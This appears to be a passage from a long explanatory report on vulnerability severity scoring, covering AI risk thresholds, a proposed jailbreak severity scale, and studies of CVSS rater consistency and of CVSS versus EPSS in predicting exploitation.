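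In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) make the corresponding case for AI models. A risk threshold might be that a model must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They point out that a company accepts some risk whenever it releases a model. It might accept a 0.01% increase in the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon without ever having decided that this was acceptable.

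A common unit, such as expected deaths, would also let a company compare dangers. Without one, it might set its cyber threshold at a much lower level of risk than its biological threshold and misdirect its safety effort. Capability thresholds can also be too strict if the people who set them consider what a model could do but not how likely anyone is to use it that way. Like the Frontier Model Forum, Koessler and colleagues see value in companies committing in advance, because companies have strong incentives to decide afterwards that a risk was acceptable.

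The main difficulty is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. US aviation regulators can require that certain catastrophic failures occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours because they have long records of flights and failures. AI has few past incidents, so estimates depend on risk models and expert judgement. A company could also produce a conveniently low estimate and make it look more precise than it is. For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies continue for now to rely mainly on capability thresholds for release decisions, but use risk thresholds to help set them.

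### Jailbreaks and the history of CVSS

On 30 June 2026, Anthropic proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, which are techniques that get an AI model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Anthropic modelled the scale on CVSS and drafted it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Chris Hughes, who writes about software security, responded that July with Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), which draws on all three traditions.

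He argues that developers will never eliminate jailbreaks, just as they have never eliminated software flaws, so they need a common scale for deciding which ones to deal with first. He thinks the worst outcome would be for every AI company and regulator to use a different scale, as security teams had to before CVSS.

But Hughes expects a jailbreak score, if people use it alone, to fail in the same way as a CVSS base score. The same jailbreak is a minor problem in a customer-service chatbot and a serious one in an agent that can change a company's live systems. A useful assessment would have to cover what the model can reach, what it can do without approval and what a successful attack would cause. Hughes also finds gaps in the alternatives to CVSS. EPSS leaves out how important the affected system is, the KEV catalog covers only confirmed attacks, and SSVC depends on data that are still incomplete.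 He would combine them.

Such a combination leaves much of the work to the organisations that use AI. Hughes predicts that most will not do it, because most never adjusted their CVSS scores. If he is right, most organisations will use a scale unadjusted even when it is sound only after local adjustment.

Hughes also wants a body independent of the AI companies to maintain the scale. He prefers OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security and is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. He discloses that he is a founding member of the scoring project, but that doesn't invalidate his concern about companies rating their own products.

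### The case against the comparison

Hughes's analogy works best for jailbreaks, which, like software flaws, are numerous and varied. A decision to release a model is different, which is the basis for doubting that CVSS offers many lessons for it. Koessler and colleagues supply several premises for this argument, although they do not apply them to CVSS. They write that the risks of AI may come largely from a small number of high-stakes decisions, that there are few incidents to learn from, and that the worst outcomes may be improbable and unprecedented.

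Defenders, by contrast, use CVSS to decide which vulnerabilities to fix first. Tens of thousands of new CVEs appear each year, and defenders later learn that attackers used some of them. A rule that ranks many flaws badly can still be useful if it does better than the alternatives on average. If defenders rank a flaw too low, they can move it up the next day.

A developer makes only a few major releases a year, so its errors have little chance to average out. Suppose it releases 20 models under the same gate and none causes a disaster. If each release had carried a 14% chance of disaster, a record with no disasters would still occur about 5% of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). By the usual 95% standard, 20 safe releases therefore cannot rule out a risk of roughly one in seven per release. For 10,000 flaws, none of them exploited, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 3 in 10,000 per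 flaw. Both figures assume that the cases are independent and equally risky, which favors the gate because each new model is usually more capable than the last.

Mistakes can also be harder to undo with AI models. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. If the possible harm is irreversible, it may be right to delay a release on evidence too weak to justify an emergency patch. A security team will eventually abandon a rule that wastes repair time on many harmless flaws, but a release gate with just as many false alarms might be worth keeping.

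The argument has two weaknesses. First, some lessons from CVSS do not depend on the number of cases. If trained people read the same definition differently when they rate a software flaw, an AI company's staff may well do the same when they rate a model, and each error matters more when there are only a few decisions. Second, some AI gates resemble the CVSS queue much more than a release decision does. An agent may take thousands of actions a day, many of them similar, and its operator can often see soon afterwards which ones caused trouble.

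### Four cruxes

The disagreement turns largely on four questions of fact, which the following sections take up.

Reliability is the degree to which different raters, or the same rater at different times, give a case the same score. High reliability would favour fixed bands, because they provide a common language only if people mean the same thing by "Critical". Low reliability would make a deadline depend on who did the scoring. That would favour EPSS for software, since it gives everyone the same number for a flaw, but it would not help expected-harm estimates for AI, which still come from experts. Low reliability would not automatically favour decision trees either. People have to answer a tree's questions too, so supporters of trees would need to show that raters agree on those answers more often than on scores.

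A score has predictive validity if it forecasts the outcome it is used to guard against. If attackers exploit Critical flaws much more often than Medium ones, bands are a reasonable shortcut even when individual scores are wrong. If the relationship is weak, rules based on exploitation or its probability are easier to justify. FIRST could fairly reply that CVSS is meant to measure severity, not to forecast exploitation, but that defends the score and not a deadline based on it. For AI models, the outcomes may be too rare to test whether scores predict them, which would support the argument against comparing AI capability thresholds with vulnerability scores.

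Stability concerns whether a score changes after publication. A gate that acts on the first score works well if later scores rarely differ. Frequent changes would favour EPSS, which updates daily, and rules like CISA's, which respond when a flaw joins the KEV catalog. A change that reflects the start of attacks is useful, but one that comes from a second analyst reading the same facts differently shows that the score is unreliable. Similarly, an AI model's measured abilities may rise after release as users find better ways to run it. If they do, a single test before release is not enough, and the problem is worst for models that nobody can withdraw.

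Context is the information about a particular system or use that a general score leaves out. If most organisations should respond to a flaw in the same way, one published score can serve them all. Large differences between organisations would favour SSVC and CISA's new rule, provided that people supply the missing information. If they don't, a cruder score that everyone uses could lead to better decisions than a fuller assessment that few complete. Expected-harm estimates need the same information plus a credible figure for the damage, so large differences would favour them only where someone can supply both.

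## How consistently severity scores are assigned

According to FIRST's specification, a flaw's score should not depend on who assigns it. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 196 people who used CVSS in their work. They had been scoring flaws for six and a half years on average, and half rated themselves advanced or expert.

### What divided 196 users

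The researchers first asked experienced raters which metrics caused disagreements. They then picked eight real security issues where they expected those disagreements to arise. Each participant scored four of the eight from a short written description, using version 3.1. Because the researchers chose issues likely to cause disagreement, the results do not show how often raters disagree about an average flaw. But the issues were of common types, including the top three in MITRE's 2022 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses.

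The study concentrated on Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope. Participants had trouble scoring Attack Vector when a malicious PDF arrived over the internet but did its damage after someone opened it on their own computer. In FIRST's examples, the correct value is Network if the flaw is in the Chrome browser and Local if it is in Adobe Acrobat. About 30% of participants got the Chrome case wrong, and about 40% the Acrobat case.

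Participants disagreed about how to score User Interaction for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker makes a website run malicious code in a visitor's browser. In the "reflected" form, the victim must click a link prepared by the attacker, and 76% of participants answered Required. In the "stored" form, the code is stored on the website and runs whenever someone visits the page. FIRST counts the visit as an interaction, but only 58% of participants did.

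Participants' answers on Scope seem to have had little to do with the flaw they were scoring. For all five flaws that the researchers checked, about 60% of participants answered Unchanged and 40% answered Changed, although the correct answer was Changed for two of the flaws and Unchanged for the other three.

The table shows how much these disputes change the score. The last two columns list the scores that the version 3.1 formula gives for the reference vector when only the disputed answer changes.

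| Flaw | How participants split | Score with the reference answer | Score with the rival answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflected cross-site scripting | User Interaction: 76% Required, 24% None | 6.1, Medium | 7.2, High |
| Stored cross-site scripting | User Interaction: 58% Required, 42% None | 5.4, Medium | 6.4, Medium |
| Malicious PDF in Acrobat | Attack Vector: about 60% Local, 40% Network | 7.8, High | 8.8, High |
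| Malicious PDF in Chrome | Attack Vector: about 70% Network, 30% Local | 8.8, High | 7.8, High |
| Banking app that fails to check a server's identity | Attack Vector: about 60% Network, nearly 30% Adjacent | 7.4, High | 6.8, Medium |
| Database commands injected through a web form | Scope: about 60% Unchanged, 40% Changed | 7.2, High | 9.1, Critical |

In three of the six cases, changing one disputed answer moves the flaw into another severity band. For reflected cross-site scripting, two raters picked at random would disagree about User Interaction 36% of the time (2 × 0.76 × 0.24).

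Wunder and colleagues also measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which is 1 if everyone agrees and close to 0 if the answers look random. It was 0.02 for User Interaction on stored cross-site scripting and below 0.1 for Scope on every flaw. It reached 0.75 for Attack Vector on the banking app, because Network and Adjacent are neighbouring values and the coefficient treats a one-step difference as mild. But that one-step difference moves the app from High to Medium, which changes the deadline if deadlines are based on severity bands.

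Two of the eight issues involved a missing precaution, such as a web server's failure to hide its version number, which makes an attack easier but does no damage by itself. Under FIRST's rules, an issue that causes no damage should score 0, but fewer than one participant in ten gave either issue that score. One participant had already decided that the severity should be Low, and admitted to arbitrarily choosing Physical as the Attack Vector to get that result.

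### The same raters nine months later

Nine months after the survey, 59 of the participants rescored two of their original issues, mixed in with two that were new to them. Of these participants, 68% changed their severity rating for at least one of the two original issues. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) moved to a different severity band. The two percentages are consistent, because if each rating independently has a 43% chance of changing, the chance that at least one of two changes is 1 − 0.57 × 0.57, or about 68%.

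The share of ratings that changed ranged from 11 of 32 for the web server that revealed its version to 15 of 27 for a missing protection on browser cookies. Stored cross-site scripting (13 of 32) and the Acrobat flaw (12 of 27) fell in between. The researchers had chosen these last two for the follow-up because raters had disagreed about them more than about similar flaws, so 43% is probably higher than the rate for ordinary flaws. Of the changed ratings, 27 moved up and 24 moved down, so participants had not simply become stricter or more lenient. Some of the disagreement between raters must therefore come from individuals rating the same flaw differently at different times.

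### Why an error near a line matters more

The flaw in the remote-access server described earlier scores 9.8 if the rater answers None for User Interaction. If the rater answers Required, the weight for that metric drops from 0.85 to 0.62, which lowers Exploitability from 3.89 to 2.84. Impact stays at 5.87, so the sum is 8.71, which rounds up to 8.8. This change moves the flaw from Critical to High, which doubled the time allowed for repair under CISA's 2019 directive.

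Raters often face this choice. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) lists both vectors among the four most common in the NVD. The usual vector for reflected cross-site scripting is also among the four, and its severity band also depends on the User Interaction value.

The average size of rating errors is a poor measure of how well such a gate works. Suppose Anna gives 8.8 to flaws that deserve 7.8, while Ben gives 8.9 to flaws that deserve 9.0. Anna is off by a full point, but her flaws stay in the High band and keep the same deadline. Ben is off by only 0.1, but his flaws drop from Critical to High and can stay open up to twice as long. How often cases land on the wrong side of a threshold depends on how many lie near it and how far disagreements typically move them. In CVSS, changing one answer can easily move a score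 by a point, and every High score is within a point of Medium or Critical.

### Whether expertise helps

Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues (*The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments*, 2018) gave 73 people 90 minutes to score 30 flaws. The participants were 35 computing students with no security training, 19 security students and 19 security professionals. None had scored flaws with CVSS version 3 before, and all attended the same introductory seminar. The researchers compared the participants' answers with those of the group that maintains CVSS.

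People with a security background did better than those without one, but professionals had no clear advantage over security students. Differences between individuals mattered more than formal education or years of experience. The researchers show three participants' answers for a flaw that let attackers run code through a malicious fax cover page. The maintainers' answers give a score of 7.8 if Scope is Unchanged. A professional thought nobody had to open the file, which raises the score to 8.4, and a security student thought the attacker needed an account, which lowers it to 7.3. A computing student got all seven answers wrong, which gives 5.0, but reported being confident in them.

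Wunder and colleagues found no effect of experience, and all the personal factors they examined together explained only 12% of the variation in how many answers participants got right. Participants who consulted FIRST's documents while scoring tended to give better answers, though this may be because more careful people are more likely to look things up. About 30% of participants had never read the documents. When asked what the Availability metric covers, 57% wrongly included the availability of data, and only 38% gave the official answer, which is the performance and operation of the affected component. The researchers concluded that the metrics and their documentation cause more of the inconsistency than the raters do. If so, an organisation cannot solve the problem just by hiring more experienced staff.

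Both studies tested individuals who worked alone from short descriptions. But participants in the 2024 survey reported that at work, ten people on average take part in a CVSS assessment, and 55% said colleagues always or often review their scores. Published scores might therefore be more consistent than the survey answers.

### Disagreement in the public record

In a 2015 study that Wunder and colleagues summarise, Holm and Afridi had 384 people use version 2 of CVSS to score flaws from the NVD, a public database. The severity they assigned differed from the NVD's in 38% of cases. That study compared individuals' scores with a database's, but later studies compare published scores with each other.

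In *The Flaw Within*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2023) looked for NVD entries that describe similar flaws but have different scores. They used a language model to group 124,034 entries by description and type of flaw. They then extracted key phrases, such as "unauthenticated attacker", and kept entries together only if those phrases matched. If the scores within a group differed, they flagged the whole group, for a total of 12,866 entries, about one in ten.

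That number overstates the errors in the NVD because it includes every entry in a flagged group, even those with the right score. The method also got only 79% of cases right when the researchers checked it against 1,000 entries they had sorted by hand. Their leading example is three flaws in a Hewlett Packard Enterprise backup product, which share one description but score 9.8, 7.5 and 5.5. The vendor's reports showed that the flaws were different and that all three scores were right. Someone had apparently copied the first description into the other two entries.

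Privileges Required differed in about half of the flagged groups, more often than any other metric, while Scope rarely differed. In the survey, by contrast, raters could not agree on Scope at all. Analysts on one team may have settled on a shared convention for Scope, which would make their answers consistent even if they were incorrect.

Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, compared severity scores from the NVD and the CNAs. The NVD and a CNA had both published a version 3.1 vector for 44,180 flaws, and their scores conflicted for 26,931 of them, or about 61%. For many other flaws, the NVD showed only the CNA's score, which users may take as agreement. If all of those count as agreement, the conflict rate falls to about 37%. In one case, the NVD and Wordfence, a CNA, put the same flaw in different severity bands because they disagreed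 about User Interaction.

Where scores conflicted, vendors' scores were about 1.2 points higher relative to the NVD's than other CNAs' scores were, after adjusting for factors such as who published first. This does not support the worry that vendors play down their own flaws. Independent researchers who act as CNAs scored about 1.1 points lower on the same measure.

The researchers also asked the NVD, six CNAs and members of the group that maintains CVSS why scores differ. Some of the reasons were mistakes or descriptions that lacked detail, but others were legitimate. A company that distributes software with extra defences enabled by default may be right to score a flaw in it lower. A vendor may also know things about its product that the NVD's analysts cannot see. If one CVE allows both an easy attack and a harder one that does more damage, raters can reasonably disagree about which to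 score.

Several of these problems appear in the scoring of a 2019 flaw in runC, a tool for running software in isolated containers. SUSE and Red Hat, which distribute Linux, rated Attack Complexity High. The NVD and Canonical, another distributor, rated it Low. SUSE thought the attacker needed ordinary privileges, and the other three said none. Two analysts who had carried out the attack disagreed with all four, because they had needed full administrator rights inside the container. Despite these disagreements about the facts, the scores range from 7.5 to 8.6, all within the High band.

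Agreement seems to have improved recently. Before 2025, 48% of CNAs typically differed from the NVD on at least one metric, and from February 2025 to March 2026 only 16% did. Better descriptions may partly explain this, since very short ones became much rarer. However, a missing NVD score counts as agreement in both percentages, so some of the improvement could come from the NVD's backlog, if its staff gave fewer flaws a second score.

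### Whether the formula is sound

Even if all raters gave the same answers, the formula could still turn them into a misleading number. Spring and colleagues understandably complained that nobody had justified the formula. The specification does not explain why Impact contains a term raised to the 15th power, or where the weights come from.

According to Mell, Spring and colleagues, members of the CVSS group described a set of real flaws as vectors and sorted them into five levels of severity. They then hired mathematicians to find an equation that would give each vector a score in the right range. No equation they tried fitted every case, and the worst miss was half a point outside the intended range. Spring and colleagues used this half-point as the margin of error in their example of a flaw scoring 8.9. However, it measures how far a score falls outside its intended range, so it does not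 show that any given score is accurate to within half a point. For a vector that the experts called High, a score of 7.1 has a deviation of zero because it is within the High range, while a score of 9.3 has a deviation of 0.4.

Jonathan Spring, who had led the criticism, helped NIST test the formula. Twelve experts from the CVSS group compared vectors two at a time and said which was more severe, and whether by a little or a lot. They covered 66 of the 2,592 possible vectors, enough to describe 90% of the flaws in the NVD. The researchers combined the twelve rankings by a voting procedure, then adjusted the existing CVSS scores as little as they could to fit the combined ranking. The average adjustment was 0.13 points, and the largest was 0.40.

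The formula therefore reproduces its maintainers' opinions closely, and it adds much less error than the people who fill in the metrics, who can move a score by a point or two with one answer. But the test does not show that the maintainers are right about which flaws are worse, because the formula would still pass if twelve experts agreed on a ranking that had little to do with the damage attackers cause.

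### Differences between versions

The same flaw can also get a different score when the standard changes. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, compared versions 2 and 3 on 113 flaws in a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that hackers attacked in 2015. The average score was 6.37 under version 2 and 7.55 under version 3. A flaw's two scores differed by 1.52 points on average and by 5.7 at most.

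The versions nevertheless ranked the flaws in a similar order. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, was 0.82 for the impact sub-scores and 0.86 for the exploitability sub-scores. A team that repairs the worst flaws first would notice little difference between the versions, but one that acts on every score of 7.0 or more would probably have more work for the same flaws. Anyone who revises a scale therefore has to revisit the thresholds that depend on it. The sample is small and comes from one industrial network, so the exact size of the shift may not apply elsewhere.

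CVSS agrees even less with other kinds of scoring systems. In *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) found almost no agreement between CVSS bands and those of EPSS or SSVC, but the systems are designed to measure different things, as the next section explains.

CVSS version 4.0 changes some of the metrics that raters disagreed on. It drops the Scope metric, and it addresses the confusion over cross-site scripting by using separate values for passive and active user interaction. But extra values also give raters more ways to disagree, and the group that maintains CVSS still needed several meetings after the release to clarify the User Interaction metric.

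The nearest thing to a reliability test of version 4.0 comes from *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a study of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments. Eight people rated threats to the protocol on the eleven version 4.0 base metrics and ten further factors for AI agents, and the researchers calculated severity bands from their answers. In 111 of 120 ratings (92.5%), the band matched the one that a single earlier rater had produced.

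This agreement is far better than any in the studies of version 3.1, but the conditions were easier. The raters practised on two examples beforehand, and the questionnaire told them which system architecture to assume. The severity bands also came from AIVSS, a scoring system for AI that combines CVSS with the ten extra factors, rather than from version 4.0 itself. The result suggests that people can agree when someone tells them what context to assume, but it does not show that version 4.0 would produce the same agreement on ordinary flaws described in little detail.

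### Scores from language models

A language model could score flaws much faster than people, and it might apply the definitions more consistently. Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *From Description to Score*, gave six models the descriptions of more than 31,000 CVEs and asked for the eight base metrics. They left out the CVE identifiers because models that saw them recalled the published vector.

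OpenAI's GPT-5 did best, matching the published answer 79% of the time on average, compared with 57% for always choosing the most common answer. It did well on User Interaction (89%) and Attack Vector (88%) but matched only 68% on Availability. Its 84.7% on Attack Complexity was hardly better than the 83.9% from answering Low every time. If its errors were independent, GPT-5 would get all eight answers right, as a correct vector requires, for about 15% of flaws. The true share is probably higher because errors tend to occur together.

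The models often failed on the same vulnerabilities. All six got Availability wrong for 28.7% of the vulnerabilities, and combining the models raised average accuracy by only one percentage point over GPT-5 alone. Jafarikhah and colleagues blame descriptions that omit essential details. The published scores, which the researchers used as the answer key, may also be partly at fault, since human raters often disagree about them. Newer models may do better, but they cannot recover facts missing from the descriptions or match an inconsistent answer key.

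A model trained on past scores can also learn one organisation's scoring habits. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang rebuilt an earlier scoring model and tested it on each CNA separately. Its accuracy on User Interaction fell by about 40% for flaws that Wordfence had scored.

A more basic problem with small models is that their scores often don't follow from their own vectors. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model without special training wrote both a vector and a score, the two matched in only 3.4% of cases. Calculating the severity band from the vector, instead of using the band the model wrote, raised agreement with the published band from 20.8% to 43.5%. Training the model on past CVEs raised agreement to 69.6%, not far above the 65.3% of a much simpler method that weighs the words in a description.

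A model that always gives the same answer to the same description would at least pass the nine-month test that people failed. But if it misapplies a definition, it will make the same mistake on every flaw of that type, whereas the mistakes of many human raters partly cancel out.

### Why users keep CVSS

Most CVSS users know about these problems and still want to keep it. In the 2024 survey, an overwhelming majority agreed that scores depend on who calculates them. Yet three quarters called CVSS useful for managing vulnerabilities, and Wunder and colleagues report that 80% consider it a useful assessment tool. Over 70% wanted to continue using it. The survey included only current users, so it missed anyone who had given up on CVSS in frustration.

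Several survey participants praised CVSS as a way to explain severity to customers, and one called it "rough guidance" for setting priorities. Another liked the questions that CVSS asks but disliked the scoring. Someone who uses the score as guidance can read the vector, question an answer and change the priority, so a disputed metric does limited harm. Nobody can do that when a rule sets the deadline from the severity band alone. Of the participants, 83% used CVSS to determine severity and 59% to prioritise repairs, but their approval does not show that it is reliable enough for automatic deadlines.

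## How well severity scores predict exploitation

CISA's 2019 directive set shorter repair deadlines for Critical flaws than for High ones. A rule like this is a good way to prevent harm only if attackers exploit Critical flaws more often than others, or do more damage with them. Data on damage are scarce, so researchers have mostly compared scores with records of attacks. They judge a rule by its coverage, the share of exploited flaws that it selects for repair, and by its efficiency, the share of selected flaws that attackers exploit.

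Most flaws have no recorded attack, so efficiency is low for almost any rule. In the 2019 paper that proposed EPSS, Jacobs and colleagues found that attackers exploited 921 of 25,159 flaws, or 3.7%, within a year of the flaws' publication. If a team had picked flaws at random, about 96 of every 100 it repaired would have had no recorded attack.

### A method from cancer research

*My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (Allodi and Massacci, 2013) applies the case-control method to software flaws. Researchers used this method in the 1950s to link smoking to lung cancer, comparing patients who had the disease with similar people who did not. Allodi and Massacci's cases were 1,277 flaws that the security company Symantec had recorded in viruses or network attacks. They compared these with random samples from the NVD, from a public database of exploit code, and from a list of 114 flaws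 used in exploit kits, which are attack tools that criminals sell to each other. They chose samples with impact ratings similar to those of the exploited flaws and repeated each draw 400 times.

They then checked whether flaws with a CVSS version 2 score of 6 or more appeared in Symantec's records more often than lower-scoring flaws. In a typical NVD sample, 5% of the higher-scoring flaws did, compared with 1.4% of the lower-scoring ones, a gap of about 3.5 percentage points. The gap was about 10 points for flaws with public exploit code and 62 points for flaws in exploit kits.

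Allodi and Massacci compared the 3.5 points with the 43% by which seat belts reduce deaths, and concluded that rules based on CVSS alone bring little security for the effort. But the 43% is a relative reduction, while the 3.5 points is the absolute difference between two small probabilities. In relative terms, the lower-scoring flaws were 72% less likely to appear in Symantec's records.

The raw counts in the 2013 paper do not support the strong claim that fixing flaws by CVSS score is no better than picking them at random, though people often cite the journal version, *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies* (2014), as evidence for it. Symantec had recorded attacks on 612 of the 7,026 flaws that scored 9 or more (8.7%), but on only 272 of the 21,715 that scored below 6 (1.3%). A team that repaired every flaw scoring 9 or more would have fixed 14% of the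 NVD and covered 48% of the exploited flaws, compared with about 14% if it had picked the same number at random.

The claim is closer to the truth for the broader rule that Allodi and Massacci tested, which was to fix every flaw that scored 6 or more. Following it meant fixing 56% of the flaws in the NVD and covered 79% of the exploited ones. About one exploited flaw in five scored below 6, so there was little reassurance in a low score either.

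Evidence of what attackers were doing predicted exploitation far better than severity scores did. Symantec had recorded attacks on 76% of the flaws in exploit kits, compared with 4% of those that had public exploit code but were in no kit, and 2% of the rest.

The result also depends on what Allodi and Massacci held constant. In an appendix, they repeat the comparison under 16 combinations of controls. The gap grew to 8.5 points when they left out software that never appears in Symantec's records. When they matched each sampled flaw to an exploited one in the same software, the gap turned negative in all eight versions with that control, by as much as 20 points, meaning that low-scoring flaws were more likely to be exploited. They warn that this control is noisy, because the NVD may list a flaw in a shared browser engine under several products.

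If the reversal is real, some of the score's apparent predictive power comes from the software in which high-scoring flaws occur. Data in the 2019 paper by Jacobs and colleagues make this plausible. Attackers exploited 21.2% of Microsoft's flaws within a year, but only 0.8% of Apple's and 0.8% of Google's. The CVSS base score does not account for the vendor or how many people use the product.

Some components of the score predicted exploitation better than others. Attackers preferred damaging flaws. Of the exploited flaws, 52% allowed a complete loss of both confidentiality and integrity, compared with 20% of those in the NVD. But the exploitability sub-score was between 8 and 10 for almost every flaw, exploited or not, so it did little to distinguish the two groups.

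### How much repair each rule requires

*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, the 2023 paper on the third version of EPSS, compared EPSS with CVSS by the amount of work each creates. The study used a model trained on data through October 2022 to score every CVE published by 1 December, then counted the flaws attacked over the next 30 days, according to sensor records.

Fixing every CVE with a CVSS score of 7.0 or more would have covered 82.1% of the exploited ones, but would have required fixing 58.1% of all CVEs, or about 110,000. Fixing every CVE with an EPSS probability of at least 0.088 would have achieved the same coverage with 7.3% of all CVEs, or just under 14,000.

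A rule's lift is its coverage divided by the share of flaws it selects, which shows how many times better it does than a random choice of the same size. The lift was 1.4 for CVSS and 11 for EPSS. Allodi and Massacci's rule of selecting flaws that score 6 or more also had a lift of 1.4, with an older version of CVSS and different attack records. Broad CVSS rules seem to beat chance consistently, but not by much.

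*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* also compared CVSS and EPSS at the same workload, about 15% of CVEs. CVSS covered 33.5% of the exploited flaws and EPSS covered 90.4%. Efficiency was 6.1% for CVSS and 24.1% for EPSS, so even with EPSS, about three in four repairs went to flaws for which the sensors detected no attacks that month. Repairing every flaw tagged "code execution" is a much cruder rule, but it also did better than CVSS, covering 48% of the exploited flaws with 17% of CVEs.

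It would have been surprising if EPSS had done worse than CVSS, because it uses the CVSS metrics and much more information. Its 1,477 variables also cover the vendor, the flaw's age and mentions on social media. The variables for published exploit code were the most influential group.

The developers of EPSS ran this test themselves, using outcomes from the same sensors that had supplied the model's training data. Training could therefore fit EPSS to what those sensors tend to detect, an advantage CVSS lacked. The test also included flaws that attackers had been using for years, so EPSS could gain coverage by forecasting that old attacks would continue. Such forecasts help a team with a long backlog, but they are easier to make than forecasts about new flaws.

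The 2023 figures are also for a model no longer in use. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) announced its successor in March 2025, and version 5 followed in June 2026. Empirical Security puts the latest improvement at 23%, again the developers' own figure.

### New flaws after 30 days

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) set a harder test in *Ties at the Top*. They asked what a team would catch if it chose which new flaws to examine 30 days after publication and had time for only 5% of them. They reconstructed each flaw's CVSS and EPSS scores as of that day from archived records, so later corrections could not help either system. They excluded flaws already in the KEV catalog and counted a success when CISA added a selected flaw within the next 180 days.

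The first group contained 38,368 flaws published between 17 March and 31 December 2025, of which 40 later joined the catalog. With a budget of 1,919 selections, choosing by EPSS score found 16 of the 40 and choosing by CVSS score found 5, while random choice would have found 2 on average. The second group, from the first quarter of 2026, contained 15,141 flaws, of which only 11 later joined the catalog. With 758 selections, CVSS found 4 of them and EPSS found 3.

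The table gives the lift for each rule, calculated from the published figures.

| Test | Rule | Share of flaws selected | Coverage | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allodi and Massacci, raw counts | CVSS 9 or more | 14.2% | 47.9% | 3.4 |
| Allodi and Massacci, raw counts | CVSS 6 or more | 56.2% | 78.7% | 1.4 |
| *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, December 2022 | CVSS 7.0 or more | 58.1% | 82.1% | 1.4 |
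| *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, December 2022 | EPSS 0.088 or more | 7.3% | 82% | 11.2 |
| Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2025 | CVSS, top 5% | 5% | 12.5% | 2.5 |
| Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2025 | EPSS, top 5% | 5% | 40.0% | 8.0 |
| Martinuz and Ceravolo, early 2026 | CVSS, top 5% | 5% | 36.4% | 7.3 |
| Martinuz and Ceravolo, early 2026 | EPSS, top 5% | 5% | 27.3% | 5.5 |

Lift can be compared only between rules that select similar shares of flaws, because the highest possible lift depends on that share. A rule that selects 58.1% of flaws cannot have a lift above 1.7, even if it catches every exploited flaw, while a rule that selects 5% could reach 20.

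The difference between EPSS and CVSS in 2025 is probably not due to chance. EPSS alone caught 14 of the later listings, CVSS alone caught 3, and both caught 2. If each of the 17 flaws that only one system caught had been equally likely to be caught by either, a split at least as lopsided as 14 to 3 would occur about 1.3% of the time. Martinuz and Ceravolo did not run this kind of test, because flaws may not be independent of each other. In early 2026, the two systems differed by only one flaw, and each flaw caught adds 1.8 to the lift.

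Neither list would have served a busy team well. In 2025, one in 120 of the flaws EPSS selected later joined the catalog, compared with one in 384 for CVSS. Of the flaws that later joined the catalog, 21 of 40 in 2025 and 6 of 11 in early 2026 were on neither list. Merging the lists would not have helped much. In 2025, the merged list would have held 3,570 flaws and caught 19 that later joined the catalog, while EPSS alone, with a budget of 10%, would have selected 3,837 and caught 20.

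Missing scores explain only part of the gap between CVSS and EPSS. In the 2025 group, every flaw had an EPSS score, but 17.6% had no usable CVSS score after 30 days, including 6 of the 40 that later joined the catalog. Among the other 34, which had both scores, EPSS still caught 12 and CVSS caught 5.

Most of the CVSS scores in the test came from CNAs and other outside bodies. When Martinuz and Ceravolo excluded those scores, CVSS caught only one flaw in 2025 and none in early 2026. An organisation that trusts only NIST's own scores would therefore have got very little help from CVSS, even before NIST stopped rescoring flaws that a CNA had already scored.

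### Thousands of flaws at 9.8

CVSS scores have one decimal place, which allows at most 101 different values, and many flaws share the same few scores. One of these is 9.8, the score of the remote-access server flaw described earlier. In the 2025 group, 241 flaws scored above 9.8, which left 1,678 of the 1,919 places on the CVSS list for the 3,743 flaws that scored exactly 9.8. The list could not be filled using the score alone, because these flaws were all tied.

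Martinuz and Ceravolo had decided beforehand to break ties by taking the flaws published earliest. Six of the 3,743 tied flaws later joined the KEV catalog, and this rule picked two of them, for a total of five with the three from above the tie. The best possible choice among the tied flaws would have raised the total to nine, and the worst would have lowered it to three. EPSS identified 16, so it did better in 2025 under any tie-breaking rule.

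In early 2026, CVSS narrowly beat EPSS because ties were broken by publication date, which has nothing to do with severity. Only 169 flaws scored above 9.8, leaving 589 places for the 1,434 flaws tied at 9.8. Taking the earliest first filled those places with flaws published up to 11 February, which happened to include three of the four tied flaws that later joined the catalog. That gave CVSS a total of four, against three for EPSS. Other choices could have given CVSS anywhere from one to five. Picking at random from the tied flaws would have given it 2.6 on average, a lift of 4.7, slightly below the EPSS total.

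EPSS avoids most of this problem because its probabilities are much finer. Its ties at the cutoff never involved more than 19 flaws.

A gate with a fixed threshold needs no tie-breaker, since every flaw at 9.8 gets the same deadline, but the team then cannot control its workload. If the team had examined every flaw that scored 9.8 or more, its 2025 list would have grown from 1,919 to 3,984 flaws, and its early 2026 list from 758 to 1,603.

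Flaws scored 9.8 were also less dangerous than their score suggests. In 2025, 0.16% of them later joined the catalog, about one and a half times the average for all flaws. The rate for flaws scored above 9.8 was 1.2%, or 12 times the average, though this rests on only three cases. In early 2026, flaws scored 9.8 joined the catalog at nearly four times the average rate, but this rests on only four cases.

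### Whether a good forecast has to be a high one

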